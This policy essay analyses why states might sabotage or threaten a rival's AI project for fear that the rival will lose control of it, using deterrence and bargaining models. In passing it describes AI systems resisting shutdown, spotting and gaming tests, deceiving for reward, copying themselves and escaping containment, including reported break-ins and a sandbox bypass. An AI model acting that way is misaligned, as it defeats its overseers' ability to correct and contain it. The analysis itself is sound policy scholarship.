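# Fear that a rival's AI will escape human control as a motive for preventive action

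## What it means to fear a rival's loss of control

States sometimes threaten, sabotage or attack one another to stop a danger before it arrives. Several writers on international security think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become such a danger. Their usual reason is that a country far ahead in AI might dominate everyone else. But a government might also want to stop a rival's AI project, even if it trusts the rival's intentions, because it doubts that the rival can control what it is building.

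Relations between the United States and China are one example. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) considered how Beijing would react to such a project. They imagined a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and easy to watch by satellite, where the stated goal was *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that China would not sit idle while the United States gained the power to dictate terms or risked losing control of its AI.

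Chinese leaders watching that compound might fear that American leaders mean them harm. They might fear that the United States will become too strong even if its present leaders mean no harm, since those leaders could change their minds or be replaced. Or they might fear that the Americans cannot control the AI they are building. A *power motive* is a wish to act against the project because the United States may control the AI and become too strong. A *control motive* is a wish to act against it because the United States may lose control of the AI.

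Different evidence would calm each fear. Signs of goodwill help with a fear of malice. They do much less for the power motive, which depends on what a state will be able to do, and nothing for the control motive, because a well-meaning laboratory that cannot control its AI is about as dangerous as a hostile one that cannot. Even an ally can therefore provoke the control motive. A French government that trusted Washington completely could still worry that an American laboratory would lose control of its AI, and only confidence in the engineering would reassure it.

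### How an AI system could escape control

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because the operators may notice the problem and still be able to switch the system off.

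Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the mismatch may arise because developers specify the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in a thought experiment, retold in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), in which a machine of superhuman competence that is told to make paperclips and given no other values might turn people into paperclips.

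An AI system could behave well throughout training and then behave quite differently in use. Trainers can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour. Testing is of limited help because leading models can often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour to it.

Switching the system off might not work either. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so one capable enough to work this out has a reason to resist shutdown. It doesn't need to be conscious or malicious. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, without any ill will toward the ants.

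The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have already seen AI systems deceive people and knowingly break rules to obtain reward. The claim that a superintelligent system would seek power and succeed is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government can hold the control motive without settling this dispute, as long as it thinks the chance is too high to accept when someone else is taking the risk.

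Hendrycks and colleagues describe several routes to losing control, some of which matter more than others to a foreign government. Armies and companies could come to depend on AI so heavily that people no longer have a meaningful say. This would happen slowly and everywhere, so an outsider would have no particular project to strike. One person could also deliberately release a powerful system without safeguards, in which case the outsider would worry about the rival's security rather than its engineering. Automated AI research is the route that best fits the desert compound. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which its developers copy 10,000 times. Even if the whole effort went only ten times faster than today's, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress of this sort, driven by AI systems improving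 AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards. They argue that these safeguards are only partly reliable, and that nobody can rehearse the later stages at scale without risking the disaster itself. Their conclusion rests on judgement rather than measurement, but the point about rehearsal is hard to answer, because engineers normally make things safe by letting them fail on a small scale.

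The harm would spread beyond the country that lost control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet as computer viruses do, hack into critical systems, or offer its services to a foreign government. Hendrycks and colleagues add theft like North Korea's to pay for computing power and, at the extreme, engineered disease. Existing systems have done only a small part of this. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another American company, Hugging Face, using a method that did not depend on the victim being American. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman 2026) describes the episode as a US model going out of control.

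Foreigners would thus share the danger without having chosen it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The state running the project can weigh the risk against what it stands to gain. Its neighbours may gain nothing, so they could find the risk intolerable even if they agreed with that state about the odds.

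### A threat whether control is lost or kept

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that better safety work would not make a rival's project acceptable. They write that the survival of other states is at stake if the rival loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a powerful AI, because the rival itself then threatens them.

The argument is easier to examine as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that the rival loses control, *L* the harm to an outside state if that happens, and *D* the harm to it if the rival keeps control and gains a commanding lead. The outside state then faces an expected harm of

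*pL* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

The rival's safety work lowers *p*, which shrinks the first term, *pL*, and enlarges the second, (1 − *p*)*D*, so the total falls only if *L* is greater than *D*. If the outside state fears domination as much as extinction, the rival's progress on safety does not reduce the total. If the state trusts the rival and puts *D* near zero, only *pL* remains, and the only motive left is fear that the rival will lose control.

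Each half of the argument can fail. Loss of control threatens other states' survival only if the escaped system is very capable, and the systems that have escaped their restraints so far were not capable enough. A large gap in power also does not always endanger the weaker side. Canada has lived beside a far stronger neighbour for generations without expecting to be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that superintelligence would create a far greater gap, and they compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. For two nuclear-armed rivals that already distrust each other, *D* is plainly not zero. In this case, which matters most, the two motives will usually occur together, and outsiders will struggle to tell which one a government is acting on.

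### Why a state might act early

*Preventive action* is coercion, sabotage or attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas *pre-emptive action* answers an attack believed to be imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall two preventive ideas from the nuclear age: Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American thinking in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Both ideas arose from fear of a rival's growing power, and neither was carried out.

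Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI fits awkwardly into the categories of prevention and pre-emption. A state about to lose control of an AI system is not preparing to attack anyone, so action against it is preventive, even if the catastrophe is days away and the decision feels as urgent as pre-emption. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would lightly strike a nuclear-armed rival, but they think the temptation would be greatest if the other side's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

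The *security dilemma*, an idea from international relations, helps explain how states that want no conflict could reach that point. It arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. An article in China-US Focus identifies one in military AI, where each side tends to read the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to keep up. Fear of losing control makes the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing takes time and money away from safety research, so a state that speeds up to protect itself from its rival's power also raises the chance of an accident, possibly with its own AI.

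A *commitment problem* is a state's inability to make a promise that others can trust it to keep once circumstances change. Washington might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against China, but once it had superintelligence, nobody could hold it to its word. This is the classic difficulty behind the power motive. It also affects promises of caution, since a government that has agreed to go slowly may hurry when it sees a competitor gaining. But the control motive would remain even if this problem were fully solved, because Washington's engineers could take every precaution they had promised and still fail to keep the AI under control.

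### The fear in both directions

The Chinese government can fear that American laboratories will lose control of their AI, and the American government can fear the same of Chinese laboratories. Either may do so while thinking its own work safe. A government knows its own safeguards in detail but sees its rival's only from outside. It also expects to benefit from its own programme, which makes that programme's risks easier to accept.

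There are signs of this asymmetry on both sides. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, state-led channels on the Chinese platform Weibo amplified a hashtag about OpenAI losing control of its model, and another about Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese one. ChinaTalk cautions that this was not necessarily on Beijing's orders, since nationalist content attracts an audience. Chinese models have also had failures. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British government testing sandbox in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On the American side, a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review remarks that people often view China as the AI safety threat.

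The dismissal is not total, since The Straits Times also describes Chinese guidelines from May 2026 that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by their own AI agents. But if each government thinks its own risks are manageable and the other's are intolerable, each will see a demand to stop as a trick to get ahead. ChinaTalk quotes a commentary channel of Chinese state television making roughly this complaint when it says Americans label cheaper Chinese competitors "safety threats".

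### The promise of shared abundance

A more hopeful view is that advanced AI could remove much of what states fight about. *Shared abundance* is the prospect that AI makes every major party so much richer that fighting over shares becomes pointless. The technology researcher Eric Drexler presented the idea in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and later published a simple model of it in an article of the same name (Drexler, 2024). The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", an economics term for an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and no one worse off.

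In Drexler's model, two parties divide a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, one party can gain only at the other's expense. Drexler then lets the stock grow, by half in one case and a thousandfold in another, and measures the value of each party's share on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts the same. Suppose two states start with half each, and one of them compares an equal split of the enlarged stock with an attempt to seize 90% of it. If the stock grows by half, the equal split is worth ln 1.5, or about 0.4, while a successful seizure is worth ln 2.7, or about 1.0, which is more than twice as much. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the values are about 6.9 and 7.5, so a successful seizure adds less than a tenth.

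The risk of conflict strengthens the case for sharing. If a failed grab leaves the state where it began, for example, then with 50% growth, grabbing is better unless its chance of failure reaches about 59%. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make sharing better. The case for sharing would be much stronger still if failure ended in nuclear war.

The logarithm alone is not enough to support the argument, because moving from half the stock to 90% of it is worth ln 1.8, about 0.6, at every level of wealth. Drexler grants in a note that the formula misses something and appeals to how people actually judge such choices, since someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. That seems right about personal spending, but it is less obvious that governments see military strength in the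 same way.

Drexler mainly addresses conflict over resources. He thinks abundance would also soften rivalry over status to some degree, but he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic". On security, he asserts that one party's larger holdings need not threaten another, but he does not fully defend this claim in the article. He therefore addresses the power motive only in part. His model does not cover loss of control, since it assumes that the wealth its two parties divide has already arrived safely.

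Four proposals deal with the danger more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The second proposal is a universal ban on superintelligence, backed by force. The clearest case for its appeal is in *The Problem* (2024), where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The third is for a state to share *safety techniques* with its rival, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended, testing whether they do, or containing them if they do not. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even where other agreements fail. The fourth is restraint, on the view that nuclear-armed states will not attack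 each other over this fear and should not plan to.

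## Why promised abundance does not by itself remove the motive

A believable promise of shared abundance would weaken the power motive by giving states less reason to fight over shares, but it would not make misaligned AI any less likely. Shared abundance would also give every state more to lose if someone else's AI escaped control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both the power motive and the control motive as possible reasons for sabotage, though not under those names.

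### A model of the outside state's choice

A small model makes the difference easier to see. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that a good future is worth *V* to state A, and that a project in state B will destroy that future with probability *q*. This is lower than the chance that B loses control at all, since the escaped system might be too weak to do lasting damage. A can act against the project, for instance by sabotage, which removes a fraction *s* of the risk and costs A an amount *k*. A then gains by acting if

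*sqV* > *k*.

Suppose the value A places on the future, *V*, is 100, the risk of losing it, *q*, is 10%, and the share of that risk that action removes, *s*, is 50%. If A does nothing, its expected loss is 10. Action saves 5, so it is worthwhile if A loses less than 5 by acting. If abundance doubles *V*, action saves 10, and A should accept losses from acting that it would have refused before. Doubling A's wealth may not double *V*. On the logarithmic scale in Drexler's model, each doubling of wealth adds only a fixed amount of value. *V* still rises, so A has no less reason to protect the future than before.

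A fixed cost suits things like exposed spies or a diplomatic quarrel. The main cost of attacking a nuclear-armed rival is the chance of a war that destroys the same future. Suppose that action adds *w* percentage points to the chance of losing everything in this way. A's expected cost is then *wV*, so *V* appears on both sides and cancels. A gains by acting if

*sq* > *w*.

In the example, A should act if it thinks sabotage would add less than five percentage points to the chance of a ruinous war, and otherwise hold back. This limit is the same whether the future at stake is comfortable or very rich.

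Drexler's model gives A a safe option, an equal split. A has no such option when it fears that B's AI will escape human control, because it risks losing everything whether it acts or not. Abundance would weaken this motive only if it increased what A would lose by acting faster than it increased the value of the future. That could happen if A came to depend heavily on trade with B, but the promise of abundance does not guarantee it.

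### Why the rival would run the risk

B's leaders would also lose the future that their project endangers. Why would they go on?

B may think the danger is smaller than A does. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), examines a similar disagreement, about who would win a war. Fearon starts from the principle that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two governments disagree, then either one knows something the other does not, or at least one has reasoned imperfectly about a complicated matter. Both explanations fit AI. B's engineers have test results that A has never seen. And since no one has observed the later stages of an intelligence explosion, two competent teams could draw different conclusions from the same results.

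Talking may not settle the matter, because each side has a reason to mislead the other. B wants A to believe that B's AI is under control, whether or not it is, and A may exaggerate its alarm if doing so makes B slow down. Fearon regards private information, combined with incentives to misrepresent it, as one of the two main reasons rational states end up at war.

B may also want the private gains of being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

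Suppose two teams are competing, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and skill also ranges from 0 to 1. If enmity, *e*, is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, each team chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

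The size of the prize does not affect these results. If every good outcome became twice as valuable, the teams would make the same choices, because those depend on how a rival's success compares with their own. So abundance makes this race safer only if the loser trusts that it will get a share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its leading AI systems. The risk of losing control should therefore make being first less appealing, though they think the reduction is modest.

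Finally, B may race because it fears that someone else will build superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it thinks this would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, two outcomes it considers equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

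Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and do not conclude that a race is inevitable. In their account, each state's first choice is for neither to build superintelligence, but each would rather build it if the other is going to, so the states mainly need to trust each other. Fearon doubted that two states would fail to solve such a problem if coordination were the only difficulty, since they could talk. If governments keep racing after they have talked, the more likely explanation is that they disagree about the danger or want the prize for themselves.

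A state that is behind may be the hardest to restrain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares how two unequal states would respond to an assumed 15% risk that racing leads to catastrophe. In some cases the leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard keeps racing, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge are very uncertain. But the laggard's reasoning depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing, not on the exact figure.

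### Paying for delay

Wealth can help if A uses it to pay B to wait. Suppose B gains 5 by deploying its AI now and expects a loss of 1 from the risk that the AI escapes control, so deploying is worth 4 to B. A expects a loss of 10 from the same risk. If B agrees to a delay that A can verify and that removes the danger, any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. With a payment of 7, each gains 3.

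States have made comparable bargains over territory. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The war came anyway, but the general argument still holds. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it.

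Fearon illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Overconfidence about a war can therefore leave no deal that both sides would accept. B's overconfidence about safety is less harmful. B expects to gain 5 from deployment. If it shared A's view and expected to lose 10, it would stop without payment. Because it expects to lose only 1, A has to pay it to stop, but there is still a price both would accept. There is no such price only if B wants to go ahead more than A wants it to stop, for example if B expected to gain 12 from deployment instead of 5.

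The payment has to depend on what B does. Suppose A promises B an extra 10 whether B deploys or waits. B would still prefer to deploy. The promise has a slight effect, because B would lose this money too in a disaster. If B's expected loss of 1 comes from a 1% chance of losing a future worth 100, the promise raises that loss to 1.1. To stop B with an unconditional promise, A would have to offer more than 400. If A pays only for waiting, 10 is more than enough. General assurances that everyone will be rich are unconditional promises.

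The delay also has to reduce the risk enough to justify the payment. If B spends a year improving its safeguards and the risk to A falls only from 10% to 8%, the year is worth 2 to A, which is less than the 4 that B wants for it. Payment might also reward recklessness, since a third state that saw B collect 7 for waiting might start its own dangerous project in order to be paid to delay it.

### How promises can fail

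Even a good bargain can fail because of the commitment problem. According to Fearon, this problem is the real cause of preventive war between rational states. A declining state may fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Before 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Even if Russia had wanted to promise moderation, no one could have held it to that promise after its power had grown.

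*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a condition under which such bargains fail. A rising state can offer its rival concessions today and promise more for tomorrow, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then get by fighting. Bargaining therefore breaks down if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side has received what it could secure by force.

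In a simple version with patient states, let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war destroys, and *Δ* the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. The declining state prefers to fight now if

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, which seems to rule out a preventive nuclear war for the sake of power. But this version assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. A state whose superintelligence could disarm its rivals with little destruction would have little to fear from a later war, and its rivals would have more reason to act before it could do so.

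A promise to share abundance may not be credible even among states that would all prefer sharing. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage. One commenter on the essay put the chance below 10%. The dispute matters a great deal for the power motive because a winner that others can still punish has a reason to honour its promises.

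Delaney also writes that a rival's superintelligence would be acceptable if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and not to trample other countries. This overlooks the control motive, which no guarantee of good behaviour can remove. Better lie detection, one of the remedies Delaney suggests, cannot remove it either. It could show that B's leaders mean to keep their promises and that its engineers believe their AI is safe, but not that the engineers are right.

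Another remedy, sharing the new power, could make matters worse. Fearon observes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. If B gave A a copy of its AI, the two would be more equal in power, but there would then be two copies of a system that might escape.

Payment for delay requires less trust than a promise to share the world's future wealth, but it still requires some. B could take the money and continue in secret, so the bargain depends on A's ability to detect this. A can limit its losses by paying in instalments. B also worries that A may stop paying once B has dispersed its researchers, or may use the delay to pull ahead with its own project. The gap between the lowest price B would accept and the highest A would pay is 6. If B expects waiting to weaken its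 future bargaining position by more than that, no payment acceptable to A will make up for it. A state that keeps racing will therefore find it hard to pay its rival to wait.

Katzke and Futerman rely on verification because they think no realistic pledge between states could outweigh a threat to survival. If each side can see that the other is complying, neither has a reason to cheat, since cheating would be visible and would restart the race. But inspectors may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think states could reduce this problem by separating the chips that train superintelligence from those that run military AI.

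But knowing more about a rival is not always calming. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know how skilled each of them is, because a leader with a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead. Learning about a rival's aims can also make a state more willing to fight, as Powell says happened to Britain in 1939 when it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Likewise, inspections would reassure A only if they showed that B's AI was well controlled, and would give A a stronger reason to act if they showed the opposite.

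The cost of a lasting arrangement can become a reason to attack. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting the war at the most favorable moment. A government that had to pay for B's restraint every year could reason similarly. At the lowest price of 4 a year, a decade of delay would cost 40. Sabotage might look cheaper, though A would have to repeat it whenever B repaired the damage.

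### If AI does not end scarcity

All this assumes that the abundance arrives. Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (Journal of Social Philosophy) that AI cannot end scarcity. Rendall and colleagues say only that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and they cite Tyssedal's article as a contrary view.

Social status may remain scarce even as production grows. *A world without work?*, an article in Economics and Philosophy, argues that if people continue to care about their standing relative to others, better technology will not necessarily reduce the demand for human labour. The article is about employment, but its point about relative standing also applies to states, because only one country can be the leading power even if its rivals also become a hundred times richer.

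Lasting scarcity would weaken the hope for peace more than the case for fearing a rival's loss of control. If governments still compete over rank, a larger economy will not end the power motive, and A may be unable to pay B to give up first place. Scarcity would weaken the control motive only to the extent that a less abundant future is worth less to A. Where the main danger of acting is a war that would destroy that future, the test is still whether *sq* exceeds *w*, however abundant the future would be.

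### When the outside state is racing too

So far A has been a bystander, but the state most able to stop B's project will probably have one of its own. Suppose A's project also has a 10% chance of destroying the future, and the two risks are independent. The future then has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of surviving. If A removes all of B's risk and continues its own project, that chance rises to 90%.

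Eliminating B's risk is therefore worth nine percentage points to A, compared with ten to a bystander. Halving B's risk instead of eliminating it raises survival from 81% to 85.5%, so the highest war risk that A should accept falls from 5% to 4.5%. A's own racing makes it look hypocritical, but it weakens the motive by only a tenth. The motive would weaken more if A were more reckless. If A's own AI carried a 50% risk, removing B's risk would be worth half as much to A as to a bystander.

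The more serious objection is that A could gain the same nine points by stopping its own project, without attacking anyone. If A refuses, it must either believe its own work is much safer than B's or value being first more than those nine points, and B went ahead for the same reasons.

The result also depends on the two risks being independent. American and Chinese laboratories might both fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the training methods they both use. In the extreme case, either both projects would end in disaster or neither would.

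| What happens | Chance of survival if the risks are independent | Chance of survival if both projects would fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continue | 81% | 90% |
| Only B's project stops | 90% | 90% |
| Only A's project stops | 90% | 90% |
| Both projects stop | 100% | 100% |

If nobody could control a superintelligence, A would gain nothing by stopping B alone, because A's own project would cause the same disaster. The risk probably depends partly on who builds it, since laboratories that use similar methods can still differ in how carefully they work. The more A believes that superintelligence is inherently hard to control, and not just that B is careless, the less sense it makes to attack B and continue its own project.

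Each project may also affect the other's risk. If B is cutting corners because it fears A, a pause by A might lower B's risk from 10% to 5%, bringing survival to 95%. But A might be cutting corners for the same reason. Stopping B would then let A slow down, which could also bring survival to 95%, minus any risk of war added by the attack. On these numbers it is better for A to pause, unless B uses the pause to race ahead, like the laggard that Roussel and colleagues describe.

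## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that cannot trust a rival's promises or pay it to wait may threaten it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to emerge among the great powers. Under MAIM, each power knows that its rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so none attempts one.

Hendrycks and colleagues present deterrence by threatened sabotage both as a forecast of how states will behave and as advice on how they should. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize them for blurring the two. States might well sabotage each other's projects without reaching the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

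### Why states would threaten sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the case and answer its critics. They argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could invent and deploy new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They think rivals would find this disadvantage unbearable, whereas most military disadvantages are harmful but bearable. An intelligence explosion could also turn a small lead into a large one, and most leading companies plan to automate AI research.

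Rivals would have both the motive and the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that fixing these problems would use up time a developer needs to stay competitive. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need no new mandate.

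The threatened response escalates in stages, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage that sets a project back. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down. It also lets the threatening state show its resolve in small steps and find out whether milder measures are enough.

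Hendrycks and colleagues also want to make the standoff less dangerous. States would explain their escalation ladders to each other and discuss which projects would provoke them. They would build data centres far from cities and critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that it looked like an escalation. Inspections of data centres would gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a realistic path to an enforceable agreement, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

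### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mutual Assured Destruction relied on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before what it fears has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though it is preventive action.

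Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage meets none of them clearly. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, for instance, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions are irrelevant. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible, and the saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike.

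This is a fair answer about attribution, but it lends some support to another critic, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that this arrangement can last, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to one they can verify.

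Another of Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions bears on loss of control. Nuclear weapons are inert, and a state can keep them for decades without firing one, so other states can tolerate their possession and deter only their use. An advanced AI system might act without orders, so a government that fears loss of control has to object to anyone building or running one. Wildeford and Delaney mention a closer nuclear parallel in the treatment of countries not officially recognised as nuclear powers, for which building the weapon is already the offence. But they think that line is much easier to see than any line in AI development.

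### What the fear of losing control adds

A state can try to reassure rivals that fear only its power. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States might give its AI systems a rule against helping it overthrow foreign governments. That could calm some fears of domination if other governments believed it, but it would not reassure a government that expects the AI to break free of its rules. Fear of losing control therefore makes the threat of sabotage more believable against a rival that means well. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully automated AI research would give even allies good reason for concern.

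A state alarmed by another's AI project may still be unwilling to attack it, however. France might worry about an American project but never consider sabotaging it, because it would lose an ally and has gentler ways to influence Washington. The fear that an AI will escape human control gives many states a reason to object, but a threat of sabotage is credible only from states that would also accept the consequences of carrying it out. In practice, these are mostly rivals that also fear American power.

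Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate to curtail many of the ways people could lose control of AI. It would do so if it stopped the fastest and least supervised development, or bought time for safety research. But a stalemate can also mean that two rivals advance side by side. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending MAIM, says states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident that the gap between them would stay small. This is true if they fear a rival's power, but a rival that is exactly level can still lose control of its AI.

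The same commenter counts stealing a rival's AI model as a form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap. For a government worried about control, theft has the same drawback as sharing a copy, and it also leaves the system with less experienced people. Delaney's list of policies that would support MAIM includes stopping short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. But criminals and third countries could use the same openings. Measures that keep rivals level can therefore work against keeping AI under control.

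### Whether a threat can deter an accident

A threat works by changing someone's choice. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, and a government that is sure of its safeguards does not believe it is choosing to risk that, so it is unclear what the threat would deter.

Take states A and B from the earlier example, where B saw a 1% chance of losing a future worth 100 and going ahead was worth 4 to it. Suppose A promises to punish B if the AI escapes. B discounts any punishment to 1% of its size, so the punishment would have to exceed 400 to deter it, which is four times everything B has to lose. And if the escaped AI did destroy the future, A would not be around to carry out the punishment.

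A threat aimed at the accident itself is therefore almost useless. But Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky ways of developing AI, above all fully automated AI research, hoping to push rivals toward safer methods. B does choose its methods and can decide whether to race, whatever it believes about the risk.

Suppose A threatens to sabotage the project if B goes ahead. B thinks the sabotage will succeed with probability *t*, in which case B gains nothing and loses an amount *c* in wasted money and effort. If the sabotage fails, B gets the 4 it expected. The threat stops B if

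*tc* > 4(1 − *t*).

If B would lose 4 from a ruined project, the threat works once B thinks the sabotage is more likely than not to succeed. If B would lose only 1, it has to think the chance of success is above 80%. B's confidence in its own safeguards makes little difference. If B saw no risk at all, going ahead would be worth 5 instead of 4, and with a loss of 4 the chance of success needed to deter B would rise only from 50% to about 56%.

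Drink-driving laws work similarly. Police can enforce them with a breath test, even though many drunk drivers are sure they can drive safely. So a threat can in principle reduce accidents even when the person it restrains sees no danger, provided it targets a decision made before the accident.

B's confidence does affect whether B believes the threat, so the disagreement about safety that gives A a motive to act can also make its threat less effective. In the earlier example, A put the risk at 10%, thought sabotage would halve it, and could therefore accept up to five percentage points of added war risk. B thinks the true risk is 1%. If B assumes that A privately agrees and is exaggerating, B will expect A to accept no more than half a percentage point. If sabotage would add two points, A would be ready to act, but B would take the threat for a bluff and carry on.

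The threat also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. Beijing can threaten Washington, but Washington would then have to restrain the company managers who decide how much of their research to automate. MIRI notes that a government might instead let its companies continue, for fear that intervening would ruin whatever chance it has of winning.

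Some AI accidents could happen even if no one decided to race. Mazarr expects advanced AI to cause a long series of separate harms, some of them through models acting spontaneously, and thinks that attacking AI projects cannot remedy them. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. OpenAI could try to prevent a repeat by improving containment, without giving up any of its plans for more capable AI. A threat to sabotage only bids for superintelligence would give it no extra reason to make that improvement.

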